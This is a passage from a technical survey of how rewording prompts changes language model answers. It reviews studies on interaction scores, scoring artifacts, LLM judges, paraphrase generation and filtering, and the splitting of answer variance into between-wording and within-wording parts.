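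They then ran the model on one wording and replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from another wording before letting it continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer had differed between wordings by 2.49 nats on average, roughly a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced this difference to 1.66 nats, halfway to 1.06, and three-quarters to 0.73, roughly a factor of 2. The difference shrank in all 11 models. Copying the states of every token would have removed it completely, so the remaining difference presumably came from earlier tokens, which later layers still read in the first wording. Some reduction was almost certain under this design, and the experiment does not show that the bound explains the size of the effect.

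Within each model family, the bound rose and fell with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often a model answers a question correctly under one of two wordings but not the other, though each family had only two or three models. The results on which edits matter most are contradictory. According to the main text, reordering a template moves the hidden state more than replacing a word does, but the appendix reports the opposite for every model.

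In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the logits than the question did. This variation may have little effect on which option the model chooses. Some templates end in "Answer:", so a letter naturally comes next, while others stop after the last option. Ending in "Answer:" can raise the logits of A, B, C and D by the same amount, which makes the correct letter more probable but leaves its margin over the other letters unchanged. Liu and Chu found that the log probabilities of correct and incorrect letters changed by similar amounts, which fits this explanation. Researchers have to record the margin to find out whether rewording brings an answer closer to changing.

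### Combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, divide the model's output into contributions from groups of words. They mask some of the words in a question and its answer options, record the log odds of the correct answer, and repeat this for every combination of masked words. The contribution of a group S is

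I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)

where the sum runs over every subset S′ of the group, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the log odds when only the words in S′ are visible.

The paper's example is the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner. Suppose the log odds of the answer "beginner" are −2.0 with both words masked, −1.8 with only "green" visible, −1.9 with only "hand" visible and 1.0 with both visible. "Green" alone adds 0.2, "hand" alone adds 0.1, and the combination adds a further 1.0 + 1.8 + 1.9 − 2.0 = 2.7. Added to the starting value of −2.0, these contributions equal the model's output of 1.0 exactly. This follows from the definition, so it is not evidence that the model computes its answer this way.

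In one example, a model had to choose which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its choice from dogs to chickens. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.624 to 0.608, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" dropped from 0.518 to −0.059.

The sensitivity score divides the change in each strong contribution by that contribution's average size under the two templates, and averages the results. It is 0 when nothing changes and 2 when every contribution reverses sign. Across 50 open models, with templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators, the score ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When the answer flipped, about half of the strong contributions reversed sign and fewer than 7% stayed similar. Most strong contributions were also unstable when the answer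 stayed the same. The answer can therefore stay the same despite large internal changes, if those changes cancel out or are too small to overcome the margin.

Qin and colleagues found four factors that went with lower sensitivity:

- Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. This held when the number of weights in use was similar.
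- Prompts with worked examples produced less sensitivity than prompts without any, and the first example usually helped most.

They suggest that a change of template may send a token to different experts. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The four patterns also appeared with real paraphrases and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks.

All four factors mainly stabilized the contributions of small groups of words, and large groups remained the most sensitive. Part of this may be arithmetic. The contribution of two words combines four model outputs and that of ten words combines 1,024, so small shifts in each output can add up to a larger change for larger groups.

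The evidence on model size is mixed. Sadrieh cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts rose slightly in Llama-2 chat models, from 0.133 with 7 billion weights to 0.156 with 70 billion. Accuracy and internal contributions are different measurements, so both results can be right.

Some newer models look steady in small tests. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five large models, including GPT-5.5, gave the same moral verdict on 9 or 10 of 10 pairs of paraphrases. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) covers 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. Rewording did not reliably change how often any of four models put the living being first. But this is an average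 over all the dilemmas, so flips in opposite directions would cancel out.

### Wordings learned in training

A model learns from particular sentences, so it might connect an answer to the wording in which the fact appeared. Liu and Chu similarly suggest that if a model doesn't group prompts by meaning, it has to learn each wording separately and may learn some better than others.

If rewording changes answers mainly because models remember exact sentences, it should matter more for sentences they saw in training. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares questions built on sentences from the training data with questions built on newer ones. Several models gave quite different probabilities to paraphrases of the same sentence, but the pattern was the same for old and new sentences. Memory of exact sentences therefore cannot be the main cause in those models, although they could still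 depend on common phrasings.

While training Llama-3.2-1B, Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each of several templates of the same examples. The gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each weight. For 57% of the weights, at least two templates gave adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients reduced their length by about a fifth. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which are closest to the input words.

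This is less disagreement than random signs would produce. Each training set had about five usable templates, and five coin tosses include both heads and tails 94% of the time. The average similarity between two templates' gradients was also clearly positive, at 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. Learning one wording therefore partly helps with another.

Unfamiliar wording can have little effect on fine-tuned models when the task is narrow. *VWEN* (2026), which describes small models for paraphrasing Vietnamese, reports that unfamiliar wordings of the instructions lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by at most 0.06.

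### Answers in the wrong format

Sometimes the model's answer is still correct but no longer in the expected form. Suppose a scoring program accepts only "yes" or "no". If one wording produces "yes" and another produces "There are two butterflies in the picture", the program marks the second reply as wrong.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models on 150 questions, each with five variants that kept its content. For many variants that called for only a label or a single choice, the models replied in conversational prose, even at temperature zero. About 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label as a whole word. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as outside the set of permitted answers, but some of those replies could have been wrong labels in the correct format. Task type predicted the problem better than the model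 did.

Counting invalid replies separately helps distinguish a change in the model's decision from a change in the format of its reply. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) does this for a different problem, in which models fail after seeing too many worked examples. Qwen2-VL-2B lost half its accuracy without producing any invalid labels, so its decisions had become worse. In two smaller models, 90% to 98% of replies were invalid by the point of collapse, so their low scores partly reflected the format.

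### Does scoring exaggerate sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in published work comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with conventional rules and also with a judge, a second language model. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference answer in meaning.

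On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the conventional method compared the log-likelihoods the model gave the answer options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the true range was probably 1.7 points.

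The models' ranking also became steadier. Among the same four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A judge isn't always necessary. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave scores about as steady as the judge's.

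*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows how log-likelihood scoring can depend on wording. The probability of an option is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long or unusual phrase tends to score lower. In a Spanish question on genetics, the correct option had a log-likelihood of −19.2 when it read "transmitidos por dos progenitores" (passed on by two parents) and −11.7 when it read "De ambos progenitores" (from both parents). The model answered correctly with the shorter version. On an English test, however, rewording the options turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones, which shows that some of the original correct answers had depended on favourable wording.

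The main objection to Hua and colleagues' argument comes from their own human check. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA. For the remaining 27%, changing the template changed whether the answer was correct, which no scoring rule can explain. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, so the answer may have changed on more than 27% of the questions.

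A model's benchmark score can stay steady across prompt wordings while its individual answers change. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy hardly moved when the judge scored its answers, yet changing the template changed whether it answered correctly on 7 of the 50 questions that people checked. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the total. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that modern models' benchmark scores are steadier than earlier work suggested, but their results don't show that individual answers are steady.

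Judges are also language models with their own prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two prompts for choosing the better of two replies. GPT-4o-mini chose the same reply under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. Choosing between two replies is usually more ambiguous than checking one against a reference answer. When Hua and colleagues changed the judge model on ARC-Challenge, the results barely changed. This objection therefore matters more for essays than for short factual answers.

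Sadrieh makes the opposite complaint, that log-likelihood scoring can hide sensitivity. The scorer supplies the options, and the model only has to give the correct one a slightly higher probability than the others. In use, a model has to write the answer itself, and the prompt's wording can change the answer's first word, its format and even whether the model follows the instruction. In Sadrieh's experiments, the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller under log-likelihood scoring than under ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. But ROUGE-L also penalizes correct answers that use different words, the kind of error Hua and colleagues warn about. Neither bias is a general rule, since the two studies used different models and templates.

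What counts as an error depends on how the reply is used. If software needs "yes" or "no", a sentence it cannot read is a failure, whatever the sentence means. A researcher estimating the model's uncertainty about the butterflies should separately record whether each reply is readable and which answer it gives.

### What training changes

Fine-tuning on a task can make a model recognize more ways of asking for the same thing. In *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications*, Rajamohan, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied a business-software system that chooses where to look up the data for a user's question. They had a language model write 15 variations of each of 179 questions, then compared a base model with a fine-tuned one under greedy decoding. The most common answer across a question's variations was correct for 92.7% of the questions.

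They conclude that fine-tuning reduces sensitivity to wording. Their comparison consists mainly of charts showing how many variations of individual questions led to the correct choice, and they give no overall measure of disagreement before and after fine-tuning. For a question about finding someone's rates, the number of variations answered correctly rose from none of 15 to eight (53%). This improved accuracy but may not have improved consistency, because the original model could have given the same wrong answer every time, while the fine-tuned model gave at least two different answers. The study is stronger evidence that fine-tuning improved accuracy on these questions than that it made the answers more consistent.

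Sadrieh's thesis compares ways of fine-tuning models on 48 datasets and tests the models on 11 others. Mixing several prompt templates for each task in random order gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but did not reliably reduce the variation between templates on individual questions.

Sadrieh's own methods deal with the conflicting gradients. One of them works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each template of the same examples.
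2. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero.
3. For each weight, add up the remaining values and keep the sign of the total.
4. Average only the nonzero values with that sign.

If three templates call for adjustments of +3, +2 and −1, an ordinary average gives +1.33 and this method gives +2.5. On the two small models, where training changed all the weights, this method and a close variant nearly halved the variance between templates on questions that the model could solve with at least one template. The advantage disappeared on the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA adapters. The gradients conflicted about as much in those models, so the advantage probably disappeared because merging gradients weight by weight doesn't suit the way adapters store changes.

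*Position* (2026) argues that training should explicitly aim for consistent answers across paraphrases, and *RoParQ* (2025) presents a test set and a fine-tuning method for this purpose. The test set keeps only questions on which a judge model's confidence varied between paraphrases, so it cannot show how common inconsistency is in ordinary questions.

This kind of training may not carry over to new tasks. Sadrieh tested a method that penalizes a model for giving different output probabilities when the same example is written in two templates. It was the best method on Llama-3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training with a single template. Training for one kind of consistency also may not improve another. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes training GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not the prompt hinted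 at the answer the user wanted. On 600 other questions with ten paraphrases each, the entropy of its answers was 0.70 nats before training and 0.76 after. A control model also scored 0.76, so the training had not helped with paraphrases.

Consistency can also be worthless, since a model that answers "B" to every question never changes its answer when the prompt is reworded. Sadrieh examined six difficult examples by hand. The merged-gradient model gave the same answer under every template in four of them, and that answer was wrong in at least one. If training makes wrong answers consistent, readers can no longer use disagreement between prompts to detect those errors, so any claim of lower sensitivity should include accuracy on the same questions.

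### Ambiguous questions

A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a prompt is reworded. Rajamohan and colleagues give the example "What product do I hold?", which could refer to the items a business sells or to those it has available now. It could be reworded as "Which products do I sell?" or "Which products do I have in stock?", and these need different data. Neither rewording is a strict paraphrase, because each specifies one meaning where the original allowed both.

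Studies of prompt sensitivity often mix the two cases. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, and a second model answered all the versions. Some variants were ordinary paraphrases or changes of style, while others deliberately added vague terms, irrelevant background or typing errors. A third model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation between versions, and a linear fit of this relationship had an R² of 0.70.

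Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but much of it could arise without any special property of good prompts. Scores that average close to 100 have little room to vary. A variant that damages the instruction also lowers the average and increases the spread.

They also found that technical terms and explicit directions were more common in instructions with high, steady scores. When a program added such details to prompts, the variation in scores on coding tasks fell by 40.7%. One example replaces "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters". The first could mean checking the data's type or checking whether the values make sense, and the second allows fewer readings. Adding such details is useful when writing prompts, but it changes the request. If a researcher rewrites an ambiguous question this way before measuring paraphrase uncertainty, the result applies to the new question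 and leaves out the uncertainty about what the original meant.

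## Generating paraphrases with another language model and checking them

Measuring paraphrase uncertainty on a whole test set can take thousands of paraphrases. Writing them by hand takes too long, so researchers usually have a language model write them and then filter the results. The uncertainty estimate will be too low if the paraphrases are too alike, and probably too high if they change the question.

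Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks and prepared the questions as follows.

1. They fixed everything except the question, including the instructions, the decoding settings and the scoring.
2. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several versions of each question. Each request specified either a change of structure, such as reordering clauses, or a tone, such as casual or polite.
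3. They discarded rewrites that shared too many words with the original.
4. Two other models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each remaining rewrite asked the same thing.
5. A smaller model scored whether the original implied the rewrite and whether the rewrite implied the original. Both scores had to exceed 0.75.
6. They kept the questions that had at least five usable wordings, and kept the original wording in each set.

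### What may change

Faghih and colleagues reworded the question, which shows what happens when users ask for the same thing in different words. Barrie and colleagues study researchers who use language models to label texts, so they reworded the labelling instruction and kept the texts the same. If both the question and the instruction change, it is impossible to tell which one changed the answer.

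Multiple-choice options should keep the same wording and order, as they do in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites a study in which reordering the options alone lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 2% to 3%.

The output format should stay fixed too. Barrie and colleagues ended every instruction with the same format requirement, but GPT-3.5 still returned some labels in the wrong form. When it sorted survey answers about the most important political issue, removing the malformed labels sharply raised agreement between instructions, so format was the main problem. When it predicted votes from short voter profiles, removing malformed labels made little difference, so the labels themselves were unstable.

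A rewrite should not add or remove facts. "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" and "Which English playwright wrote *Hamlet*?" have the same correct answer, but the second adds a hint. Keeping the original questions in the set helps to detect such changes, because a large accuracy gap between originals and rewrites suggests that the paraphraser made the questions easier or harder. Faghih and colleagues compared ten pairs of smaller and larger models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The smaller models averaged 88.0% on the original wording and 85.7% across all wordings. The rewrites may have lost information, or the models may have seen the published wording in training.

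However, the original wording may not be typical. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the median model's result for the original wording differed from its result for most wordings on 15.3% of questions.

### Choosing and instructing the paraphraser

Barrie and colleagues generate the paraphrases with PEGASUS, an older paraphrasing model, instead of the model that does the labelling. They do this to make the procedure easier to reproduce and to reduce endogeneity, in which the thing being measured influences the measuring instrument. A model that paraphrases its own prompts may tend to produce wordings it handles well, which would make it look more stable than it is. If it misinterprets the original prompt, it can also repeat the error in every paraphrase and then answer them all consistently. And if several models each write their own paraphrases, they are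 tested on different prompts.

Using the model under test to write the paraphrases avoids the need for a second model, and its rewrites can reveal how it understood the question. This is useful for finding out why it failed, but less useful for estimating how often it will fail. Studies do not always keep the paraphrasing model separate from the tested models. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewrites for Faghih and colleagues and was also one of the models they tested, which may have helped it slightly.

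The paraphrasing model should be told to preserve the meaning and to vary the wording in a specific way, because repeated requests for "a paraphrase" can produce nearly the same sentence each time. Specific requests can also introduce errors. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), a GPT model asked to vary the prepositions changed "The family with young kids" to "The family alongside young kids". Reading a sample of the rewrites is the simplest way to catch such errors.

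A paraphrasing model can also refuse to reword a question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, the model refused 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit content. That is too few to affect an average much, but refusals could remove many of the most important questions from a test set about sensitive subjects.

### Removing near-duplicates

A rewrite that barely differs from the original adds little information. Faghih and colleagues calculate

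overlap = number of shared words / number of words in the shorter text

and discard rewrites with an overlap above 0.8. "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" shares five of its seven words with "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?", so its overlap is 0.71 and it stays. Changing only "the image" to "this image" gives an overlap of 0.88, so that version goes.

This filter compares each rewrite only with the original, so two nearly identical rewrites could both stay and give one wording double weight. Comparing every pair of rewrites avoids this. The filter also removes very small edits, which can change a model's answer, as when capital letters in "ANSWERS" changed a model's choice of animal. An estimate made after filtering therefore reflects only the effect of larger rewordings.

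### Temperature and the Prompt Stability Score

A higher temperature makes the paraphraser's wording more varied but also more likely to drift in meaning. Barrie and colleagues use this deliberately in their Prompt Stability Score. At each of 25 PEGASUS temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0, they generated ten variants of an instruction. GPT-3.5 then labelled up to 500 texts with each variant, at its own fixed temperature of 0.1. The score is Krippendorff's alpha,

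α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the labels that different variants gave the same text, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives about 0. Suppose two variants disagree on 10% of texts. If each gives "yes" to half the texts, chance disagreement is 50% and alpha is 0.8. If each gives "yes" to 90%, chance disagreement is only 18% and alpha drops to 0.44. A low alpha can therefore mean that one label dominates, so it helps to report the raw disagreement too.

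Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a rough benchmark for agreement, taken from studies of human coders. Across 12 labelling tasks, agreement generally fell as the PEGASUS temperature rose. On several tasks, including labelling the tone of news articles and attitudes to Donald Trump in tweets, it fell below 0.8 or fluctuated widely at fairly low temperatures. Repeating one instruction 30 times gave high agreement on most tasks, so randomness between runs cannot explain most of these drops.

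They do not filter the variants for equivalence. If agreement falls while the variants are still close to the original, they conclude that the labelling is fragile, and if it falls only at high temperatures, they blame garbled instructions. They treat temperatures up to about 2 as mild. But temperature does not measure how much the meaning changes, so someone still has to read the variants, which their software lists for this purpose. The full set of tests cost about $158, but 2% of the texts were enough to recover the basic trends for most datasets.

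### Checking that the question is still the same

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) built a test of whether vision-language models answer reworded questions about chest X-rays consistently. They warn about rewrites that turn "Is there X?" into "Can X be ruled out?", which concerns the same finding but has a different correct answer.

| What the X-ray shows | "Is X present?" | "Can you rule out X?" |
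|---|---|---|
| X is clearly visible | Yes | No |
| X is clearly absent | No | Yes |
| The image is too poor to tell | Cannot tell | No |

A model that answers every question correctly would appear to contradict itself. Reversing the second answer would not fix this, because "no" in the last row does not mean that X is present. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a program that searches for phrases such as "rule out" and "no evidence of" and excludes pairs in which only one question contains such a phrase. More general checks use embeddings, entailment, a language model as judge, or human reviewers.

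**Embedding similarity.** An embedding represents a text as a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match and is 1 when they are the same. It takes little compute but can miss important details. Alkaeed used it to select medical synonyms, and one of the examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". There is no standard threshold. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose 0.90 after inspecting 100 pairs, while *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) treats values of 0.64 to 0.72 as evidence that meaning was largely preserved. The two used different embedding models, so their scores are not directly comparable.

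**Two-way entailment.** One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In an example from Wahle's *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025), "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but without further context the second does not entail the first. Checking both directions catches rewrites that lose or add detail. Questions are neither true nor false, so Sadanandan and Behzadan adapt the test by keeping a rewrite only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray.

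**A language model as judge.** *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) reports that a small entailment model was right on 85% of 400 hand-labelled items and GPT-4 on 98%. Sadanandan and Behzadan used GPT-5-mini as their judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with it on 458 of 500 pairs. This is reassuring, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

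A model can judge two questions equivalent and still answer them differently. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested GPT-5-mini on the 500 questions that had caused the most flips across models. In one dataset, it changed its answer on 19.3% of the rewordings, although it had judged them equivalent to the original questions.

**Human review.** People are too slow to check every rewrite, but they can check a sample. Five annotators reviewed 1,072 pairs for Faghih and colleagues and agreed with the automatic filters on 96.9% to 98.0%, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K they disagreed on 2.3%. If that were the share of unfaithful rewrites, and errors were independent, a question with six rewrites would have a 13% chance of including at least one. For comparison, the median model got about 20% of GSM8K questions right under some wordings and wrong under others. Not every unfaithful rewrite changes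 the result, but those that do can inflate a measure that counts a question as unstable after a single change.

Even published paraphrases need checking. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat "collapsed lung" as equivalent to pneumothorax and "lung collapse" as equivalent to atelectasis. Pneumothorax is air around the lung, while atelectasis is lung tissue that has lost its air. Everyday language uses "collapsed lung" for both, so a model's answer may change because the question's meaning changed, not because the model is inconsistent. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human review would strengthen their validation.

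### The Prompt Lottery study

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested how rewording the prompt affects models that grade other models' replies. For each criterion, such as whether a reply is correct or understandable, Claude 3 Opus wrote four variants of an existing prompt. Five models then graded the same replies with all five prompts at a temperature close to zero.

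They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance. Repeating one prompt five times gave 0.89. Agreement across the five prompts was 0.24 according to the main text, but the average in the table of results by task is 0.40. Either figure is a large drop, but it can be attributed to rewording only if the prompts were equivalent.

- **Embedding similarity averaged 0.93.** The prompts are about the same subject in similar terms. One changed criterion in a long prompt might hardly affect this number.
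- **Word overlap was 0.38.** This is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two prompts together. It shows that the wording differs substantially, but is no evidence that the meaning stayed the same.
- **Human raters gave an average of 76 out of 100** for how far two prompts require the same task. On a scale from 1 to 5, this would be about 4. The raters considered the tasks similar but, on average, not identical.

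Subasic and colleagues also cite the raters' agreement (a kappa of 0.78) as support for equivalence. But this shows only that the raters gave similar ratings, not that the ratings were high. They may have agreed that some pairs were less equivalent than others.

The prompts within a group clearly differ. In the group for scoring general quality from 1 to 10, the criteria are accuracy and completeness in one variant, and clarity, usefulness and appropriateness in another. A clear but false reply could deserve a low score under the first and a higher one under the second. In a group for comparing a reply with a reference answer, one variant defines the middle score as "moderate overlap", another defines it as about half of the information, and the original does not define it. In each of two groups for scoring summaries, one of the five prompts includes a reference summary that the others lack.

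Agreement averaged 0.28 for general quality and 0.69 for groundedness, where all five prompts ask whether the evidence supports the reply. This difference would be expected if changed criteria caused part of the drop. They probably did not cause all of it, because agreement was only 0.31 for the prompts about whether a reply is understandable, which are close in meaning. However, if nearly all the replies were understandable, kappa could be low even when the marks rarely differed.

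The best evidence that the prompts are equivalent is an experiment in which ten people marked 650 items using the same prompts. Their kappa was 0.80, so the prompt differences apparently affected people less than models. Subasic and colleagues rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If the original scale ran from −1 to 1, 0.80 would correspond to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, which is still above the models' average.

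They also found that embedding similarity did not predict agreement between prompts (correlation −0.11) and concluded that models respond to superficial features of wording. But the similarities ranged only from 0.92 to 0.95, which would make a correlation hard to detect, and an embedding that does not reflect a changed criterion cannot predict the effect of that change.

The effect on model rankings varied by task. When the judges marked answers to factual questions, 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts changed a model's rank. On one set of everyday dialogues, the general-quality prompts never changed the ranking, even though their criteria differed.

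Combining prompts appeared to help. On one dataset, marks given by more than half the prompts had a correlation of 0.63 with human marks, compared with 0.54 for the average of all five prompts. The 0.63 figure seems to leave out replies without a majority mark, which are probably the hardest to mark, so the comparison may favour the majority marks.

The study is strong evidence that the choice between reasonable marking prompts matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of strict paraphrases. The fall from 0.89 to 0.69 on groundedness is probably closer to the effect of wording alone.

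### Whose wordings the estimate represents

Even faithful rewrites are only a sample of what one paraphraser tends to write. Faghih and colleagues want to estimate how often a model succeeds across all reasonable wordings of a question, but nobody knows how often people use each wording. They give every accepted rewrite equal weight and acknowledge that the rewrites are not a sample of how real users phrase questions.

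In the X-ray study, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, tended to answer more cautiously when a question was formal. An internal feature linked to this behaviour was strongly active for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and barely active for "Big heart?" A paraphraser told to write fluent sentences would rarely produce the second question, so its rewrites would miss some of the variation that users' wording causes.

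Some indirect evidence suggests that models write less varied text than people. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a diversity score of 79.60 for model-written responses and 89.15 for human ones, where a higher score means less repeated phrasing. The models' responses were about three times as long, which may affect the score, and they were answers rather than paraphrases. The result makes it plausible that model-written paraphrases underestimate the uncertainty from prompt wording, but it does not show by how much.

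Writing the paraphrases by hand gives more control. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of models' ideas for alien creatures, uses five handwritten rewordings. They avoid "extraterrestrial", which might encourage stranger ideas, and "animal", which might narrow them. One model's mean score was 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings, so even careful rewording changed the score. But handwritten prompts reflect their author's habits too, and five is a small sample.

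Filtering can also change the mix of questions. The final set used by Faghih and colleagues included only 106 of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Requiring five usable wordings favours questions that are easy to rephrase, and models may be more or less stable on the excluded ones.

Paraphrases that are too similar to each other lower the estimate of wording uncertainty, and paraphrases that change the question's meaning usually raise it. These two errors can cancel out and leave a plausible number. Repeating the measurement with a second paraphraser, and with some questions that users typed, gives a better idea of the error. An imperfect sample of paraphrases can still be useful. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that sampling answers across paraphrases improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

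### How many paraphrases are enough

One paraphrase is not enough to describe a prompt's performance. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) tested 42 paraphrases of a single prompt, and the 95% interval for agreement with human labels ran from 0.50 to 0.71. How many paraphrases are needed depends on what the researcher wants to estimate.

For estimating an average over a test set, using a few wordings on many questions is often better. Faghih and colleagues simulated a fixed budget equal to asking every question once, and checked how often an estimate came within five percentage points of the full result. Two wordings on half the questions reliably recovered the mean success rate for every model on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was MATH-500, where only 53 questions remained. Three wordings on a third of the questions often did worse.

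An individual question needs more paraphrases. If ten independent paraphrases all produce the same answer, the probability that another would change it could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 45% with five paraphrases and 14% with 20. These figures apply only to wordings from the same paraphraser, since generating more of them does not correct its bias.

The share of questions with at least one flip grows with the number of paraphrases, so no number is enough for it to settle. For MedGemma-4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan report flips on 12.4% of questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% with four and 18.2% with five. The model's answer changed on 4.8% of individual paraphrases. If these changes were independent, the shares of questions with a flip would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%. The lower observed rates suggest that flips cluster on certain questions. The share of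 individual paraphrases that change the answer does not automatically grow as more are tested, so it is the better figure to compare between studies.

### Which rewordings change answers

Small changes in vocabulary often affect answers less than changes in how a question is framed. In the X-ray study, replacing words with synonyms changed 7.7% of answers, restructuring sentences changed 8.3%, and rewordings in the negation category changed 39.4%. Elsewhere the paper gives different figures, 10% to 15% for restructuring and 25% to 35% for changes of framing such as "Can X be identified?", but negation or framing has the highest rate in both sets.

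Some of the negation effect may come from changed meaning. The judge rejected 93.3% of the negation rewrites, yet the paper lists 16,714 of them in the filtered data. If those were the 6.7% that passed, GPT-4 would have written about 250,000 negation rewrites. But at five or six rewrites per question, it wrote at most about 161,000 rewrites of all kinds. The paper must use the category in more than one way, so it is unclear how many of the rewrites behind the 39.4% figure passed the judge.

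Alkaeed also reports that models handle synonyms better than reordered sentences. This is weak support, because the models are older and some of the evidence comes from reordering answer options rather than rewording questions.

Subasic and colleagues looked at whether features of marking prompts, including the role given to the judge, the sentence form and the level of formality, made different models agree with each other. Only a stricter output format seemed to help, and its effect was not statistically significant after they controlled for the other features.

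The wordings that change a model's answers also differ between models. Sadanandan and Behzadan recorded which questions made each model change its answer, and the correlation between pairs of models averaged only 0.07. Paraphrases chosen because they change one model's answers may therefore reveal little about another model.

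## Computing paraphrase uncertainty from the answers

A researcher gives the same model each of V wordings n times, using the same settings and a fresh conversation each time. The variation among the V × n answers splits into variation between wordings, which estimates paraphrase uncertainty, and variation within each wording, which estimates sampling uncertainty.

### Splitting the variation

Suppose a vision-language model answers four paraphrases of the question about the two monarch butterflies, five times each. Wordings A and B always produce "yes", wording C produces it four times out of five, and wording D only once. Let p_v be the share of "yes" answers to wording v, and p̄ the average of these shares, here 0.75. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of all 20 answers is p̄(1 − p̄) = 0.1875. The law of total variance splits it exactly:

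p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/V) Σ (p_v − p̄)² + (1/V) Σ p_v(1 − p_v)

The between-wording variance, (1/V) Σ (p_v − p̄)², measures how far the wordings' "yes" rates lie from their average. The within-wording variance, (1/V) Σ p_v(1 − p_v), measures how much answers to the same wording vary, on average.

Entropy splits in the same way as it did for a seed ensemble, with wordings in place of trained copies:

H(p̄) = (1/V) Σ KL(p_v ‖ p̄) + (1/V) Σ H(p_v)

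| Wording | "Yes" rate | Squared distance from 0.75 | Variance within | Divergence from the average (nats) | Entropy within (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.288 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.288 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.007 | 0.500 |
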